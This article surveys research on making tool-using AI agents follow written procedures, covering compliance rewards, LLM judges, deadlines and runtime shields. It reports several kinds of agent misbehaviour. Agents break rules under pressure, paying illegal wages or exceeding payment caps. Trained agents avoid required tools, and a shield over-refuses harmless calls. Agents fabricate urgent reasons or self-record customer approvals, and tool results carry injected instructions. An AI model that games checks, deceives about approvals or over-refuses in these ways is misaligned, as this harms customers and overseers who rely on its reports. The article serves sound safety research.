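*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained an agent that listens to a user and can call tools before the user has finished speaking. Without a term for acting early in the GRPO reward, early tool calls on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 21%, even as accuracy rose. Restoring the term brought them back up to 61%. Rewarding correct answers evidently wasn't enough to preserve early tool calls.

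The compliance term should matter most for rules that don't affect the outcome, such as getting a confirmation that the customer would have given anyway. *RLVP* (2026) focuses on such rules, which an agent can't learn from an outcome reward alone. It subtracts reward from the specific action that breaks a rule, adds reward for fulfilling a pending duty, and standardizes these scores separately from the outcome reward. AgentLTL's arithmetic tasks are a poor test of such rules because so many of their steps determine the answer.

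Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, ran the kind of control that AgentLTL lacks, though with a different training method. The agent, Qwen3-8B, handled banking, travel and office tasks in which tool results contained malicious instructions, such as an order to send money to a stranger. A program checked every tool call against written rules. One rule depends on the conversation history, because it allows the agent to email only recipients the user has already named.

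The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of runs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Yu kept the preferred runs the same and varied only how to choose the rejected ones:

| Rejected runs | Share that broke a rule | Violating runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 37.2% |
| Failures without any violation | 0% | 31.9% |
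| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
| Runs that broke a rule | 100% | 10.3% |

The agent committed fewer violations after training when the rejected runs contained more of them. This is good evidence that training with a rule checker can improve compliance beyond what training on success and failure achieves. Part of the difference comes from cutting off the rejected runs at the forbidden call. When they were cut at a random point instead, a single training run ended at 16.9%, still below the alternatives.

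The agent also learned to avoid some tools. In the travel tasks that required a change, such as adding a calendar entry, success fell from 64% to zero. After Yu applied DPO to τ²-bench's airline tasks, the agent made no bookings, cancellations or other changes in 60 conversations. It therefore broke no rules about them, and it still passed 32% of the attempts. This agent would get a perfect compliance score if the score counted only violations. AgentLTL's rules give some protection against this because they also require the agent to make certain calls.

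Yu links the avoidance to the training data, in which some tools rarely or never appeared in a permitted use. An agent needs examples of both allowed and forbidden refunds to learn when a refund is allowed. In the travel tasks, however, even 25 legitimate calendar entries weren't enough.

### When breaking the rule pays

AgentLTL trained one small model in a single training run. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that larger models, which can more easily answer from memory, might respond differently. AgentLTL's tools always return the same number for the same input, whereas real tools fail and return ambiguous results, and real customers change their minds.

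A more basic limitation is that the agent's whole task is to follow the procedure. The prompt states every step, and skipping one gains the agent nothing except fewer calls. In an office, an obligation often competes with another of the agent's goals, such as meeting a sales target or satisfying an impatient customer.

Other studies suggest that this makes a large difference. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents setting wages faced a cost target that tightened in stages until it reached 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of eight models then paid an illegal wage. In matched runs where the target didn't tighten, the agents complied fully. The violations began as soon as a new target could not be met legally, so a test with easier targets would have shown no sign of them.

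*EAIR* (2026) tested a limit that agents can break through actions that are each permitted. Each agent in a customer service team could approve payments of up to 20 dollars, but the team had a cap of 40 dollars per quarter. The team exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes, nearly always through several permitted payments. The rate of such violations was 70% under mild pressure to meet performance targets and 87% under strong pressure. The experiment had no condition without pressure, so the agents may simply have failed to keep track of the total.

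Agents can break rules they remember. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents under pressure to finish procurement tasks worked around rules and openly justified doing so. The pressure can also be implicit. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that behaved worse when told how their performance would be measured than when directly ordered to reach the result. One explanation it offers is that a direct order makes the conflict with the rule more obvious.

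None of these four studies trained agents to resist pressure. Yu comes closest, since a malicious instruction is a kind of pressure, and the trained agent's violations also fell from 37.7% to 11.0% under a style of attack not used in its training. A simple first test for AgentLTL would be to give the trained model a six-step procedure and a user who demands the answer within three tool calls.

### A language model as the judge

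A compliance reward can also come from a learned model instead of a program. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes rule-based checks from reward models trained on preferences and from language models that act as judges. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used a judge to train agents with GRPO in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. Their method, MOSAIC, addresses general safety rather than a company's manual. The agent plans each step, may write out a safety check, and then either calls a tool or refuses the task through a refusal tool.

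For each training task, the agent makes four attempts. GPT-4o, the judge, compares every pair and decides which attempt is safer and more appropriate. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so each attempt gets between 0 and 3 points from its three comparisons. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalize very long turns. The judge has no list of rules, only instructions that the agent should refuse harmful tasks immediately, shouldn't refuse benign ones, and should lean towards helping in unclear cases.

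One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. A user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy, which is a harmless request:

| Attempt | Judge's points | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and reads the research file, then answers | 2.5 | +1.26 |
| Refuses | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| Answers in general terms without using the tools | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Lists common frequencies without using the tools | 0.5 | −1.26 |

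The advantages here come from the judge's points alone. The best attempt won, but training would also reinforce a needless refusal, contrary to the judge's instructions. The comparisons were inconsistent. The first attempt beat the refusal and the refusal beat the third attempt, but the judge called the first and third a tie. The judge was also biased towards the attempt it read first, which it preferred in about 60% of comparisons in one training run. Random ordering keeps this bias from favoring any particular attempt but adds noise to the reward.

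Agarwal and colleagues trained four models on about 2,000 tasks and tested them on different benchmarks:

| Model | Harm score on malicious tasks | Benign tasks refused | Direct attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |
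| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 84% → 79% |

The refusals and completions come from separate benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B became safer, while Phi-4, which had refused far too much, became more helpful and easier to attack. Agarwal and colleagues say the training adapts to each model's main weakness. The differing results also mean that nobody can predict whether the reward will make a given model more or less careful.

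Most of these figures come from a single training run. Six further runs of Qwen2.5-7B produced harm scores from 0.03 to 0.15, so small differences in the table mean little. Their average of 0.10 is still well below the untrained model's 0.18. Benign completion averaged 92% in those runs, so the apparent drop to 84% was probably chance.

Agents trained with a judge that labels each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate" by itself fell for 44% of the attacks hidden in tool results, compared with 33% for the pairwise method. If all four attempts get the same label, GRPO gives the agent nothing to learn from, whereas pairwise comparisons usually still separate the attempts. The evidence is again weak, since one of the six repeat runs with the pairwise method reached 43%.

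### What each kind of reward misses

Pairwise judging has a serious flaw for written temporal rules, because it can reward an attempt that breaks them. Suppose all four attempts issue a refund without confirmation, and one explains the refund more politely. The judge may rank that attempt highest, and GRPO then reinforces everything in it, including the unconfirmed refund. A compliance score would give all four the same value, which would provide no training signal about the rule but wouldn't reward the violation. However, the judge can penalize harm that no written rule covers. It also reads the conversation, so it could detect that a customer never said yes.

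Elkoussy and Perez compared a rule with a judge on the same traces, though not for training. Agents had to find where a function is defined in a software project. The rule required every file and function named in the answer to appear in something the agent had read. Of 1,917 traces, the rule passed 20.9% and the judge passed 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, largely because both rejected most traces. Their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

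Many of the responses that passed the rule were not correct answers. An agent that read the wrong file and then named it passed, because the name appeared in its trace. Refusals also passed, because they name no file. With a stricter prompt that favored refusing over guessing, 92% of the passes for Qwen3.5-397B were refusals. If this rule were the reward, GRPO could raise the score by teaching the agent to say "I don't know". A separate reward for correct answers, like the one in AgentLTL's training, would discourage this.

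The judge's errors are harder to find. A violation can be traced to a named rule and a numbered step, so a designer who notices that refusals pass can fix the rule and rescore every old trace with little effort. A judge's verdict may change if the same traces come in a different order. For the refund rule, the language model would probably work better only as the labelling function, which decides whether a message confirms a particular refund. The model could still misread "sure, whatever", but a person could check that label against the message.

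## Deadlines: whether agents keep track of time

Deadlines, which AgentLTL's experiments left out, come in three kinds. A step deadline is measured in the agent's own actions, as in "reply within three steps of a complaint". A clock deadline is measured in minutes or days, as in "answer every customer within 30 minutes". An event deadline is set by an event rather than a number, as in "send the figures before the board meeting starts".

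### Steps, minutes and events

LTLf can already express a step deadline, by nesting the "next" operator:

G(complaint → (reply ∨ X(reply ∨ X(reply ∨ X reply))))

The automaton for this formula counts down the steps left to reply. A complaint moves it to "three steps left", and each step without a reply takes it to "two left", "one left" and then "violated". A monitor can therefore confirm a breach three steps after the complaint, without waiting for the run to end.

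LTLf can also express an event deadline. The formula ¬meeting W figures has the same form as the refund rule, but the meeting starts whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing breaks the rule.

Clock deadlines are the difficult case. Suppose that in two runs a customer asks a question, the agent looks up the order, and the agent answers. The customer waits four minutes for the answer in one run and four hours in the other. Both runs contain the same events in the same order, so any LTL formula over those events has the same truth value for both.

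Metric temporal logic gives every step a timestamp and every operator a time window. F_[0,30 min] answer is true at a step if an answer occurs there, or at a later step no more than 30 minutes afterwards. The customer rule becomes

G(question → F_[0,30 min] answer)

A designer who prefers LTLf can have outside software insert an event such as "30 minutes since the question" into the trace, much as Xiao and colleagues keep their counters outside the formula. With or without LTLf, the monitor needs its own clock, because an agent stuck in a slow call adds nothing to the trace, and a monitor that reads only finished calls would detect the breach late.

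A time window can also cover the past. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) give a rule that accepts consent only if it was given in the past 24 hours. They found that agent security benchmarks never record the timestamps such rules need.

A deadline written with a backward time window can restrict when an agent acts without requiring it to act. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a policy that urgent casualties must be evacuated within the hour. Its formula allows a launch for an urgent casualty only if the casualty event occurred within the last hour. This forbids late launches but doesn't require any launch, so an agent that sends no aircraft complies, and an agent can't launch for a casualty who has waited 61 minutes.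 Requiring evacuation within the hour takes a forward window, G(casualty → F_[0,1 h] evacuated).

The same paper warns that a monitor must treat each tool call as one time point. A single call can make several facts true at once, such as that a channel is open and a record has been moved. If the monitor gives each fact its own time point, the deadline windows become misaligned and no error message appears.

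### An answer three minutes late

Suppose a customer asks at 10:00 why a parcel hasn't arrived, and the agent has 30 minutes to answer. The manual requires it to look up the order, get a report from the courier and have the warehouse check for a replacement. The agent thinks for a minute before each call.

| Call | Duration of the call | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2 min | 10:03 |
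| Get the courier's report | 14 min | 10:18 |
| Have the warehouse check stock | 12 min | 10:31 |
| Send the answer | 1 min | 10:33 |

Every step is in the right order, and the calls take only 29 minutes together. The four minutes of thinking make the answer late.

The agent could have met the deadline if it had started the courier and warehouse requests together at 10:04 and answered by 10:20. It lost that chance 26 minutes before the deadline, when it made only the courier request and waited for the result.

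A language model can easily lose track of time. Its input is text, so it can tell the time only if the software supplies timestamps or a clock tool. Its own reasoning also takes time, and the text it produces doesn't show how much.

### Judging how much time has passed

Timestamps alone help less than one might expect. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models conversations in which an agent had already looked up something such as a stock price or a regulation. After a short, medium or long gap, the user asked a question that depended on the earlier result. Human annotators had judged whether the agent should look it up again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the annotators clearly agreed.

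Guessing scores 50% on this measure. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. With timestamps, most models made more tool calls, whether or not people wanted a fresh lookup. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. An office agent would need to judge when a fresh lookup is needed for any approval that expires.

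Newer models handle time better in some respects. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks, including coding, web research and document editing. All three could check a clock. Each model attempted each task three times and was told to work for the full stated period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

| Model | Ended within 5% of the request | Ended later than that | Typical miss | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times more |
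|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. On one hard question with a requested time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from that point, and answered after 15 minutes.

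A request to work for a full 20 minutes differs from a deadline because a small overrun still satisfies it. An agent can also work for the requested time without using it well. In 14 of 158 classifiable Astra runs, the agent issued an explicit sleep command after it appeared to have finished.

To meet a deadline, an agent also has to predict how long the work will take. All three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the work took a median of 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found larger overestimates on agentic tasks, by a factor of 5 to 10. Overestimating is safer than underestimating if it makes the agent start early, but it could also make the agent skip a required step it had time for.

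When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a finished run had taken, the models did well if the transcript contained time cues. Without those cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6. The models evidently work out elapsed time from timestamps and logs, so they would probably lose track of a deadline if compaction removed these, even if the summary kept the rule.

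### Acting before time runs out

An agent may be told the deadline and still fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a hiring package within four, five or six minutes. The agents were told that each message used up time at 150 words per minute, the speed of human speech.

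When GPT-5.1-chat-latest received the time limit only once, at the start, it closed 4% of 300 deals. With a countdown on every turn, it closed 32%. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, it closed 98% to 100%. The agents under the clock had enough messages to reach a deal, since they averaged 6.7 per negotiation and five were almost always enough under a message limit. The comparison is imperfect because an agent with a message limit doesn't have to consider the length of each message, but it suggests that a good score on deadlines counted in steps is weak evidence that an agent can meet deadlines measured in time.

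A plain reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown, although it didn't include the time left. Part of the difficulty is therefore acting on time pressure, which here meant accepting a decent offer. The effects varied among the ten model configurations. A countdown raised GPT-4.1 from 45% to 72% but left Claude Sonnet 4.5 below 4%, possibly because that model negotiated badly in general. In follow-up tests in May 2026, an instruction to work out the remaining time before each move raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36%, while GPT-5-mini fell from 16% to 14%.

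An agent's own reasoning can make it late. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in games that keep running while the model reasons, advancing one step each time it generates a set number of tokens. An agent built on DeepSeek R1 that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. An agent that always answered within the limit kept its score as the pace rose, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Running both kinds of reasoning in parallel worked best, and the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 between 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per step.

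*Gaia2* is closer to office work, with simulated apps for things like email and shopping. *ARE* (2025) describes its platform, which keeps time running while the agent works. Some scenarios require the agent to start an action at the right time on its own. Of all these tests, they come closest to testing whether an agent remembers to do something later. According to *Gaia2* (2026), GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Such failures could come from slow reasoning or from acting at the wrong moment.

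In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents spend a simulated workday among colleagues played by another language model. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds however long the agent thinks, so an agent that misses a deadline has chosen or ordered its actions badly. The best of eleven models, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68% of single attempts and passed all three attempts on 50% of tasks. Agents passed 89% of the checks on whether work was correct, complete and on time, but this category doesn't separate lateness from other mistakes.

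The benchmark also shows that acting in time and refraining from forbidden actions are different skills. Higher reasoning effort reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but forbidden actions by only 10%. In one task, Astra had to wait for a sales manager's written approval before offering an advertiser a new slot, but it made the offer too early on two of three simulated days. An agent under more time pressure could be more likely to do this.

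Tests that involve deliveries have much longer delays. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent runs 20 vending machines and has to order stock early enough to allow for delivery. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which has a single machine, found that performance often deteriorated over long runs even though each subtask was simple. Both benchmarks also test decisions about stock and money, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the agent ordered too late.

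### Training on time information

Training can improve how models use timestamps. Cheng and colleagues found that a general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect, and that detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini but few other models. They then trained open models of up to 8 billion parameters on the human judgments with DPO, and all of these models improved greatly on scenarios that weren't in the training data. The models learned when to refresh old information, which is different from finishing something on time.

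*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to work within time limits on reasoning problems and text games. The model could call a timer. It first imitated examples of time-aware work from larger models, then trained with Timely-RL, a version of GRPO with a time limit in the reward. The tests used three sets of problems and allowed three quarters of the time each problem had taken without a limit. The table gives the percentage of answers that arrived on time.

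| Training | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then GRPO without a time limit | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then Timely-RL | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the gain came from imitation. Timely-RL added 6.7 points on AIME, probably two problems out of 30, and nothing on MATH. GRPO that rewarded only correct answers undid much of what the model had learned about time. An agent that can keep deadlines could therefore lose this ability in later training that ignores them.

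Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on versions of the video games Frogger and Snake that don't wait for the player. New observations entered the model's input while it was still reasoning, and the games sped up over the course of training. The researchers then tested it on an unfamiliar Frogger task, a round trip through traffic, with the cars moving after every 50 tokens:

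| Training method | Won | Failed through a wrong move | Failed by not moving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The model must move at every update | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Real-time training | 69% | 12% | 19% |

Forcing the model to move on time replaced one kind of failure with another. With 400 tokens per update, the forced model won 97% of its games, so the forced moves were harmful only when time was short.

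One Snake task combined time pressure with an ordering rule. The snake had to eat five numbered items in ascending order, a task the model hadn't trained on. The snake ate 89% of the items on average with 200 tokens per update and 60% with 50. On the tasks the model had trained on, the score fell only from 94% to 85%. Some games in the ordering task may have ended in a collision with a wall, so the drop there doesn't directly measure how often the model broke the ordering rule.

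None of these studies trained an agent on deadlines as obligations, such as answering a customer by a set time while following the rest of a manual. Timely-RL limits how long the model spends on its own problem, and the games penalize slowness even though no one has been promised anything. Schneider and colleagues also measured time in tokens, which makes their results repeatable but leaves out delays from slow tools and from people who take an hour to reply.

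### Rewarding punctuality

A reward for meeting deadlines has to account for violations that are detected only after the mistake that caused them. In the parcel example, the agent's mistake was to wait for the courier at 10:04 before starting the warehouse check. The automaton detects the violation at 10:30, while the agent is waiting for the warehouse. A penalty at that step would discourage the warehouse check, which the manual requires. GRPO could still reinforce the better choice if another attempt in the same group had started both requests together and finished at 10:20.

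If the trainer knows how long each call takes, it can penalize the mistake directly by tracking the slack, which is the time left before the deadline minus the shortest time in which the agent could finish. At 10:03 the agent has 27 minutes left and needs at least 17, so the slack is 10 minutes. At 10:18 it has 12 minutes left and needs at least 15, so the slack is −3 minutes. The courier request reduced the slack by 13 minutes. SLoSa's reward used a similar measure, the number of actions still needed to reach the goal, but real calls rarely have such predictable durations.

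A reward for speed can also teach an agent to skip steps. Timely-RL gives no reward for a late answer, even a correct one, and a small fixed reward for a wrong answer on time. An agent that is running out of time therefore does better to submit any answer than a late one. This is sensible in a mathematics exam, but in the parcel case the agent could skip the warehouse check and answer at 10:20. If punctuality adds 1 to the reward and skipping the check subtracts 0.5, this attempt scores 0.5 and the careful answer at 10:33 scores 0, so GRPO reinforces the shortcut.

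Timely-RL also gives correct answers a larger bonus the more of the allowed time they use, to encourage thorough reasoning. A correct answer that uses half the time gets 71% of the full bonus, and one that uses nine tenths gets 99%. An office would usually want the agent to finish early instead, because an agent that plans to finish just before the deadline will miss it whenever a call takes longer than usual.

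One remedy is to score every attempt that skips a required step below every attempt that is only late, much as SafeGen-LLM was meant to rank its failures. Another is to give each rule its own limit and multiplier, as in PPO-LTL. For example, the limits could allow 5% of answers to be late but no confirmations to be skipped. Nobody seems to have tested either remedy on deadlines.

The designer also has to choose when the clock starts. Suppose an agent must issue a refund within 30 minutes of a request, but only after the customer confirms. If the customer takes 40 minutes to reply, the agent can't keep both rules, and training will push it towards the breach with the smaller penalty. Starting the clock at the confirmation, with G(confirm → F_[0,30 min] refund), removes the conflict. However, an agent that never asks for confirmation would then probably never face a deadline, so the manual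 also needs a deadline for asking, such as G(request → F_[0,10 min] ask).

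## Agent-C and MENTOR: checking each action before it runs

Every training method described so far makes violations rarer, but none guarantees that the agent will wait for the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund. A shield, which is a program between the agent and its tools, can guarantee this, at least if somebody has written the rule down correctly. It checks each proposed call and passes on only the permitted ones, so a forbidden refund never reaches the payment system, even if the model assigns it a high probability.

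Agent-C (Kamath et al., December 2025) mainly refuses forbidden calls. MENTOR (Anand et al., October 2026) also specifies what the agent should do next.

### Agent-C's check, step by step

In τ-bench, a simulated customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. In one test, the agent opened the order without first identifying her, even though DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy, was checking its calls.

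Agent-C needs the identification rule in a small formal language. Its software then translates the rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about every step of a trace or about some step. For Sofia Li's case the result is roughly

∀t: if step t opens order o, then ∃t′ < t: step t′ looked up a user and returned the owner of o

Each time the model writes a tool call, the software does the following:

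1. It fetches any facts that the rules mention but the trace may lack, such as who owns the order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far.
3. It asks Z3, a widely used solver, whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy all the rules.
4. If the answer is yes, the call runs. Otherwise the software discards the call and has the model generate another.

If the agent tries to open the order before the required lookup, the solver finds no valid continuation, because the lookup had to happen earlier. The same call passes after a successful lookup.

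Generating another call takes less computation with an open-weight model. The software has access to the probability of each token, so it returns to the start of the tool's name and samples again with a penalty on the rejected choice. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so the software has to send them the whole prompt again. If a set number of attempts fail, it adds an error message to the model's input and moves on. A forbidden call stays blocked however many times the model repeats it, unlike in the warning mode that Elkoussy and Perez tested.

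Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench's 165 ordinary tasks and added 34 with malicious customers, who want something the policy forbids. Across all 199 tasks, the shield raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The malicious customers account for much of the gap. Without the shield, Claude followed the rules in 93% of ordinary shop tasks but in only 24% of those with a malicious customer. In one of these, the customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and Claude attempted it although its system prompt forbade this.

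Task success rose too. These are the figures for the ordinary tasks, in percent:

| Model and domain | Conformance, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Success here means completing the task without breaking a rule, which favors the shield. An unshielded run that satisfied the customer but skipped the identification counts as a failure. Some of the gain may still be real, because blocking a bad call can also help the agent complete the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking raised success when the call would have silently corrupted the database beyond repair.

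Claude broke a rule in 30% of its unshielded airline runs. The shield prevented all of those violations, but Claude's success rate rose by only 1.5 points, about the size of the error range.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules they gave the solver. The measured 100% confirms that the software does what the proof predicts, but not that the rules match the policy or that the recorded facts are true.

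The paper's example identification rule accepts only a lookup by email, although the policy also allows lookup by name and zip code. A system that enforced the rule as printed would refuse to serve a customer whom the agent had properly identified by name and zip code, and its conformance score would still be 100%.

Confirmations are a bigger problem because the customer's "yes" is a chat message, and the solver receives only tool calls. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, which only records the customer's approval in the trace. The agent decides when to call it, so it can satisfy the formula ¬refund W action_confirmed without asking the customer. No conformance score based on the trace would reveal the deception.

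*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) doesn't let the agent write approval records, which removes the loophole. Its shield, written in the proof language Lean, ties each approval to one exact action and lets it count only once. This is the fresh-confirmation rule with a separate copy for each order. A person or model still has to decide whether "sure, whatever" means yes. In the τ²-bench tests, a separate model did this by reading the conversation, in place of a confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly.

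### What a refusal leaves undone

Refusing a call can prevent a forbidden act, but it can't make an agent do something required, such as answering a complaint. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that the rules a program can enforce by watching a run and halting it are exactly the rules against forbidden acts. More powerful monitors can also insert actions of their own, but a shield that only refuses calls can't. Consistent with this, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that the failures remaining behind such a shield were omissions.

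Agent-C's language can express a duty, such as closing every file the agent opens. Opening a file passes the check because the agent could still close it later. If the agent tries to finish without closing it, the software ends the run with an error and the file stays open. The proof of conformance doesn't cover runs that end this way.

Blocking actions can also leave an agent stuck. In an airline task that Anand and colleagues ran, DynaGuard refused 50 calls in a row from the small model Gemma 4, including harmless lookups. It required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, although the manual didn't require this for those calls and the agent had no way to get it. AgentSpec, a shield with hand-written rules, correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but never suggested an economy seat. In 5 of the runs, the agent booked nothing.

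Giving a reason for the refusal helps somewhat. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench, with one version of their shield that merely refused calls and another that also named the broken rule and gave a hint:

| | No shield | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions the agent later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

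The agents repeated themselves less when given the reason, but they still recovered from only 9% of refusals. Some refused actions should never happen, so the target is below 100%. At least 33 forbidden calls changed the database in the unshielded runs, and none did with either version of the shield.

Task completion fell slightly in Sankar and colleagues' tests, whereas Agent-C's success rates rose, but the two papers use different measures. Sankar and colleagues use the benchmark's own score, which also rewards a run that broke a rule on the way to the right result. An unshielded agent therefore keeps some of the credit it would lose in Agent-C's comparison.

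*Soteria* (2026) instead checks a whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. For rules such as "after writing a file, read it back", it verifies that every route through the plan contains the required follow-up. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, its agents committed no violations but completed only 9% to 19% of the tasks. The strongest agent without such checks completed 30%, but only 12% without a violation. In conversations, Soteria has to make a new plan after every message from the customer, which made it more expensive than the alternatives.

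### MENTOR's travel booking

MENTOR also refuses actions, but it gives the agent directions as well. Its main example is the travel manual, which requires a distance check and bans flights under 500 kilometres. A third rule allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

| Step | Agent proposes | MENTOR's response |
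|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Refuses, and suggests the distance check |
| 2 | Book a flight | Refuses for the same reason |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allows it; the answer is 700 km, and a booking is still due |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Refuses, and suggests the same flight in economy |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allows it; the booking succeeds |

The agent may now end the run. If it had tried to stop after step 3, MENTOR would have blocked that too, because the booking was still an open duty. MENTOR treats ending the run as another call to check, so it can enforce duties in a way Agent-C cannot.

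MENTOR turns the ordering rules and duties into a game on a finite graph to decide which calls to refuse and which to recommend. The agent moves by making a call, and the environment moves by returning a result, such as a short distance, a long distance or a failed booking. Each position in the game represents what the rules still require in the rest of the run, much like the states of the automata described earlier. Software analyzes the game once and, at each position, marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule now or makes a later breach unavoidable, and as progressing if it brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.

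| Position | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | either booking; ending the run | distance check |
| Under 500 km | flight; ending the run | train |
| 500 km or more | ending the run | either booking |
| Booking confirmed | – | ending the run |

Some calls are harmless but useless. If the agent checks the distance a second time, for example, MENTOR allows the call and attaches a reminder that a booking is still due. The agent can choose when to act on the reminder.

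Modelling the environment as a player can catch mistakes that Agent-C would miss. Suppose an agent that takes a payment must then issue a ticket, but may issue one only after a seat check comes back "available". Agent-C's solver would allow the payment before the seat check because at least one continuation works, the one in which a seat is free. In a game, the environment can reply "sold out" and leave the agent with a duty it can't fulfil, so the analysis can mark the early payment as unsafe.

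The game tracks which calls have happened for which route, but whether a booking may be in business class depends on the call's arguments. MENTOR checks the arguments separately and, when a value isn't permitted, uses Z3 to find one that is, such as "economy" in step 4.

A second language model, the labeler, turns free text into facts that the rules can use. Before the run starts, it reads the employee's request and records that the trip isn't urgent. Unshielded agents whose business-class booking failed often invented an urgent reason and tried again. With MENTOR, an invented reason has no effect because the rule uses the labeler's record of the request, not the agent's claims. An approval tool that the agent itself operates, like Agent-C's, lacks this protection.

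### How much MENTOR improves compliance

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on their own benchmark, MANTRA, where the agent receives its instructions once and then only calls tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent passed in all five runs (pass^5), without and with the shield:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62 → 77 | 64 → 72 |
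| *Sneaky Sasquatch* | 49 → 63 | 58 → 72 |
| τ²-retail | 21 → 40 | 23 → 26 |
| τ²-airline | 34 → 61 | 55 → 64 |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so Haiku may not have improved on retail, but the overall gain is clear. Weak models gained even more on AgentOrca, the first version of SOPBench. With MENTOR, the share of banking tasks that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed in all five runs rose from 0% to 76%.

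These figures are well below Agent-C's 100%, but they measure a harder task, since the agent has to both finish the task and follow the rules five times in a row. MANTRA also grades the run with its own checks, separate from the rules MENTOR enforces, so MENTOR's score falls if its rules misstate the manual. The same error would not lower Agent-C's conformance score, which measures agreement with the rules as specified.

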